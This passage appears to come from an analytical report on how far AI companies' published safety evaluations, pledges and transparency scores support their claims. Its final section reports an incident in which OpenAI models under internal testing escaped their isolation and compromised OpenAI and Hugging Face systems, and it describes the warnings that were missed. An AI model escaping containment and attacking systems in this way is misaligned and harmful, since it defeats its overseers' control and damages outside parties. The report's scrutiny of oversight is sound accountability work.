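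A developer can document a test perfectly and still fail to explain why the result is reassuring. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, found this gap in reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' safety practices. These are some of his examples:

| Developer and danger | Developer's conclusion | Published results | Missing explanation |
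|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological weapons | Its models were close to giving novices meaningful help, but not there yet | o3 did well on one test and matched or beat experts on three others | Why such strong scores didn't show that o3 had crossed the line |
| Google DeepMind, biological weapons | Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't yet give consistent or complete help with the key stages | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | How people did, and what score would have been worrying |
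| OpenAI, hacking | Its models couldn't succeed often enough at professional-level challenges | One system, Deep Research, solved 70% of them | How often would be enough |
| Anthropic, hacking | Claude Opus 4 didn't have the dangerous abilities | It did better than an earlier model that had passed two of three network exercises | Why doing better than that was still safe |

None of this shows that the models were dangerous. Stein-Perlman accepts that Google DeepMind's low hacking scores suggest its conclusion was right, but the company hadn't stated what score would have changed that conclusion. The analysts who applied STREAM to these developers' reports made the same complaint.

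Stein-Perlman also argues that developers underestimate their models' abilities through poor elicitation. On part of a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already got 0.51 from the previous version. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. On one set of hacking tests that Meta had used, other researchers raised the success rate from 5% to 100%. He thinks Meta was right that its model wasn't dangerous, although its test couldn't support that conclusion.

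Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because developers publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that elicitation can change a score enormously, but not how often developers get it badly wrong. One reader defended the developers' high thresholds on the grounds that tests don't require the long memory and continual learning that real projects do, so a model might beat experts on a test and still be little use to someone trying to build a weapon. That may be right, but a developer that relies on this argument could include it in its report.

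Later documents have addressed part of the criticism. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report set out its argument from evidence to conclusion, which allowed METR to dispute individual steps. Developers have made less progress on stating what evidence would change their conclusions. METR still found few falsifiable predictions in Anthropic's sabotage report that spring. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies that summer, found that thresholds in their safety frameworks were rarely quantitative, so readers often still can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

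### Sixteen companies and eight pledges

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models, protect model weights from theft and publish their systems' limitations, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they did.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

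Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator combinations and agreed on 75.6% of them. If each had awarded points at random to 53% of the combinations, they would have agreed about half the time. Cohen's kappa is therefore about 0.5, only moderate agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, which include "protecting children" without defining it. Meta got that point for working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

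Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average score is 17% in the abstract, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, but 22.9% in the body of the paper. The difference appears to come from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has full marks for security in the tables of the study's longer version but is listed among the companies at zero in the text. The other 15 companies scored 8 points in total. If Palantir scored zero, the average is 8 out of 48, or 17%. If it scored the full three points, the average is 11 out of 48, or 23%, and only ten companies are at zero. According to the text, no company got full marks, so 17% is probably the intended figure. Readers can find this error because Wang and colleagues published every score.

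A company with a low security score may still protect its weights well and keep the details secret so that thieves can't use them. The commitment also made little sense for signatories that develop few models of their own. But some companies published evidence for each of the security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without revealing much that thieves could use.

Companies scored highest on watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. Many got full marks because they made no models that generate either. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

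Scores based on public evidence depend on both whether a company kept its promises and whether it documented doing so. A company that kept 80% of its promises and documented half of those would score 40%, the same as a company that kept only 40% and documented them all. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so this problem was likely for the other seven.

Companies' own statements were not reliable evidence of compliance. Meta counted its public releases as sharing information with other companies, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic took a better approach by publishing a page that lists each of its commitments next to the action it says it has taken, so critics can at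 least dispute the entries one by one.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Even a pledge that outsiders can check is of limited use if the company can withdraw it before it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this with a weaker pledge that depends on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over them, it no longer promises to pause.

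The case for such a condition is that a careful developer that stops alone may not make anyone safer. Its competitors would continue, and a less careful one might build the dangerous model a few months later. The careful developer would meanwhile lose revenue, staff and influence over regulation.

The argument is reasonable, but the condition greatly weakens the pledge. At most one developer can have a significant lead, and in a close race nobody does. If every developer adopted the same condition, they could all build dangerous models without adequate safeguards and without breaking their pledges. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute similarly objected that a standard that relaxes when competitors don't follow it encourages a race to the bottom. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own commitments to pause.

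The new pledge is also harder to check. To check the old one, an outsider had to find out whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability and whether the safeguards were adequate. Now the outsider also has to measure Anthropic's lead over companies that keep their best models secret. Even then, according to the institute's reviewers, the framework commits Anthropic only to consider a pause. Anthropic could therefore consider a pause, decide against it and still keep the commitment.

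Anthropic made the change publicly, which is better than quietly ignoring the old text. Outsiders could compare the two versions and criticise the company for the difference, so the pledge did constrain it slightly. The damage to its reputation seems to have been modest. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel still gave its framework a B-, the highest grade of the nine companies. SB 53 doesn't prevent this kind of retreat, because it requires large developers to follow a framework they mostly write themselves.

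The institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they would support slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Neither company has defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide, so nobody can say what either has promised.

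### How an index turns documents into scores

Few readers have time to compare frameworks and system cards for a dozen companies, so indices summarise them in one number or letter per company. That result depends as much on the index's method as on the documents.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their large general-purpose models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe roughly this procedure:

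1. Define 100 indicators, with notes on what a company has to disclose to satisfy each. They cover the data and computing power that go into a model, the model itself, and how people use it.
2. Ask companies to submit a report on their practices. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition did so.
3. Search for public information about the other six.
4. Score each company against the indicators.
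5. Discuss the scores with the companies, which can clarify or add to their disclosures.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney, which makes image generators, and xAI, which makes the Grok models, each scored 14.

Much of the fall may reflect changes to the index rather than greater secrecy among developers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, says that the team added indicators and made several others harder to satisfy. The 2025 edition also included four companies for the first time, among them the two with the lowest scores. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all lost points too, 15.5 on average, so the new companies can't explain all of the fall. Harder indicators might explain much of the rest. Some disclosure did decline, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer,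 disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so some of the difference between two companies' scores may reflect how much time their staff spent on the assessment.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies using expert judgement instead of a points total. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance, and sent the nine companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the grades for each domain, then averaged the six results to get each company's overall score.

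The highest overall grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic. Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling future systems that might match or exceed human abilities. No company got more than a D+ in that category.

OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the institute's table and a C+ in its text, both for a score of 2.28. The C appears to be correct, because a C+ requires 2.3 points and the institute doesn't seem to round up. It gave Anthropic a C+ for 2.66, when a B- requires 2.7. The difference is trivial, but a newspaper could truthfully report either that OpenAI's grade had fallen since the last edition or that it had stayed the same.

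### What the scores measure

The institute did not tell its experts how much weight to give each indicator. Suppose a company deserves an A (4 points) for its models' results on safety tests and an F (0 points) for its record of real accidents. An expert who gives the tests three-quarters of the weight would award 3 points, a B, while one who gives them a quarter would award 1 point, a D. Their published average would be a C, a grade neither expert gave. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, readers can't tell this from unanimous agreement on a C.

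Experts may still be better judges than a formula, because a fixed checklist can give the same credit for a serious safety test and a superficial one, and a company can target the listed items. But readers have to trust the experts' judgement, whereas they could recalculate the security scores in the pledge study.

Companies can also look quite different on different measures:

| Company | White House pledges, to end of 2024 | Transparency index, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 |
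|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Middle group | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Middle group | C+ |
| Google | 77% | Middle group | C |
| Meta | 67% | Middle group | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | 95 out of 100 | Not graded |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Middle group | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 out of 100 | F |

The middle group of seven companies averaged 36 out of 100. IBM scored far higher than any of them on transparency but had only an average score on the pledges. DeepSeek was in the same transparency group as Anthropic and failed the institute's grading. These results are compatible because the three projects measure different things. The projects aren't fully independent, since two of the pledge study's four authors worked on the transparency index, and the study used a method modelled on the index's.

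A transparency score can't establish that a company is safe. Companies earn points on the transparency index for disclosing information, whatever it reveals, as they do on Clarkson's index of environmental disclosure. A developer that published every detail of a reckless training method could score higher than a careful one that kept its method secret. Disclosure mainly helps by letting other people find the recklessness. They can do that only if the disclosure is detailed enough, and no company in the 2025 index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

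The institute's grades come closer to measuring safety, since they also reflect how models perform on tests and how companies respond to accidents. But the institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty distinguishing a company with poor practices from one that doesn't describe its practices. Some indicators measure something other than safety, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, though a company with excellent security could reject that call.

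Nine companies are too few to test the grades reliably by checking whether companies with high grades have fewer serious accidents. The accident records also have the same weakness as the grades. A company that monitors its models well and publishes what it finds will appear to have more accidents than one that doesn't monitor them.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Developers also publish their own indicators. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. That month, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that its model was far from automating research. A number the company measures repeatedly should be a better warning than another such survey.

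Readers need to know what the 26% is a percentage of. If Claude leads 26 of every 100 tasks, but those tasks take an hour each and the others take five, it leads only about 7% of the hours. The figure also depends on how "leading" is defined. A model might count as leading if it plans an experiment and runs it under a researcher's supervision, but not if it runs the experiment from a researcher's plan. A slightly looser definition could add many tasks without any change in what Claude does.

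Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. This is a practical way to classify far more tasks than people could read, but developers already have reason to worry that models are biased when they mark answers from their own family. The size of the error matters too. If the rater correctly recognises 90% of the work that Claude leads, but also wrongly counts 10% of the rest, a reported 26% means a true share of 20%:

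0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%

The February figure is some evidence against this error. A rater that wrongly counted 10% of other work would have produced a figure of about 10% in February even if Claude had led nothing, and Anthropic reported less than 1%. This suggests that the rater made few such mistakes in February, but if Anthropic switched to a newer model before the second measurement, some of the increase could come from the change of rater. Anthropic could separate that effect from a real increase by having the same model rate both months' work and having people check a random sample from each.

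Anthropic has reasons to want this figure to be high and reasons to want it to be low. Reporting a high figure means admitting that a serious risk is growing, but it also advertises Claude to companies that want to automate their own research. An outside reviewer with access to the task records could re-rate a few hundred of them, which would be hard for a reader who has only the headline number. Until somebody does, the rise from under 1% to 26% is good evidence that Anthropic is giving Claude more responsibility, but weaker evidence of how much more.

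### OpenAI's containment before and after July 2026

The clearest comparison between a safety claim and later events concerns OpenAI's control over its models. In its lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. If OpenAI did say this, its account of what happened in July makes the claim very hard to defend.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main one was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

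The behaviour seen in July had emerged more than two months earlier, according to the news site CyberScoop. It also reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had, meaning that the models' tendency to act against the purpose of their task was as much to blame as the weak barriers around them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. According to The Stack, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also received a warning that its approach to training could lead to an incident of this kind.

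The alleged claim includes both constant oversight and strict control. Oversight was not constant in any useful sense if nobody noticed a model leaving its test environment. If someone did notice and the tests continued, there was oversight but not strict control.

Outsiders have confirmed less of this history than the length of the published reports suggests. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not May and June, when OpenAI could have prevented it. The public account of those months therefore depends mainly on OpenAI. Its admissions that it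 ignored warnings are fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent them, but it may have left out other warnings.

The dates also show how little outside assessors can detect. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about a month after the behaviour emerged. Its summer index then named OpenAI as the leader in risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and its work with external testers. OpenAI hadn't published anything about the problem, so the experts weren't careless to miss it.

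The index's comment on the timing of OpenAI's outside testing was more useful than the grade. The institute noted that outside testing of one model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", which left the risks of internal use largely unassessed, and urged OpenAI to assess those risks earlier. The incident a few weeks later also involved an internal model, but the institute had not predicted it, since its comment was about employees using models rather than about security tests. OpenAI was the only company to have disclosed the timing of its outside tests, and the others avoided this criticism by publishing less.

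Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack when OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July. The public might have learned much less if the models had stayed inside OpenAI's network, because when a failure has no outside victim, nobody outside the company can report it.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups the company's plans for preventing another incident under four headings: security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. A promise to improve monitoring would be as hard to check as the old claim of constant oversight. OpenAI could publish how many times a model under test got past a barrier, how long a person took to respond, and how many of those tests continued. It could also let an outside auditor compare the figures with the logs. The number of recorded breaches might rise for a while just because OpenAI was catching more of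 them.
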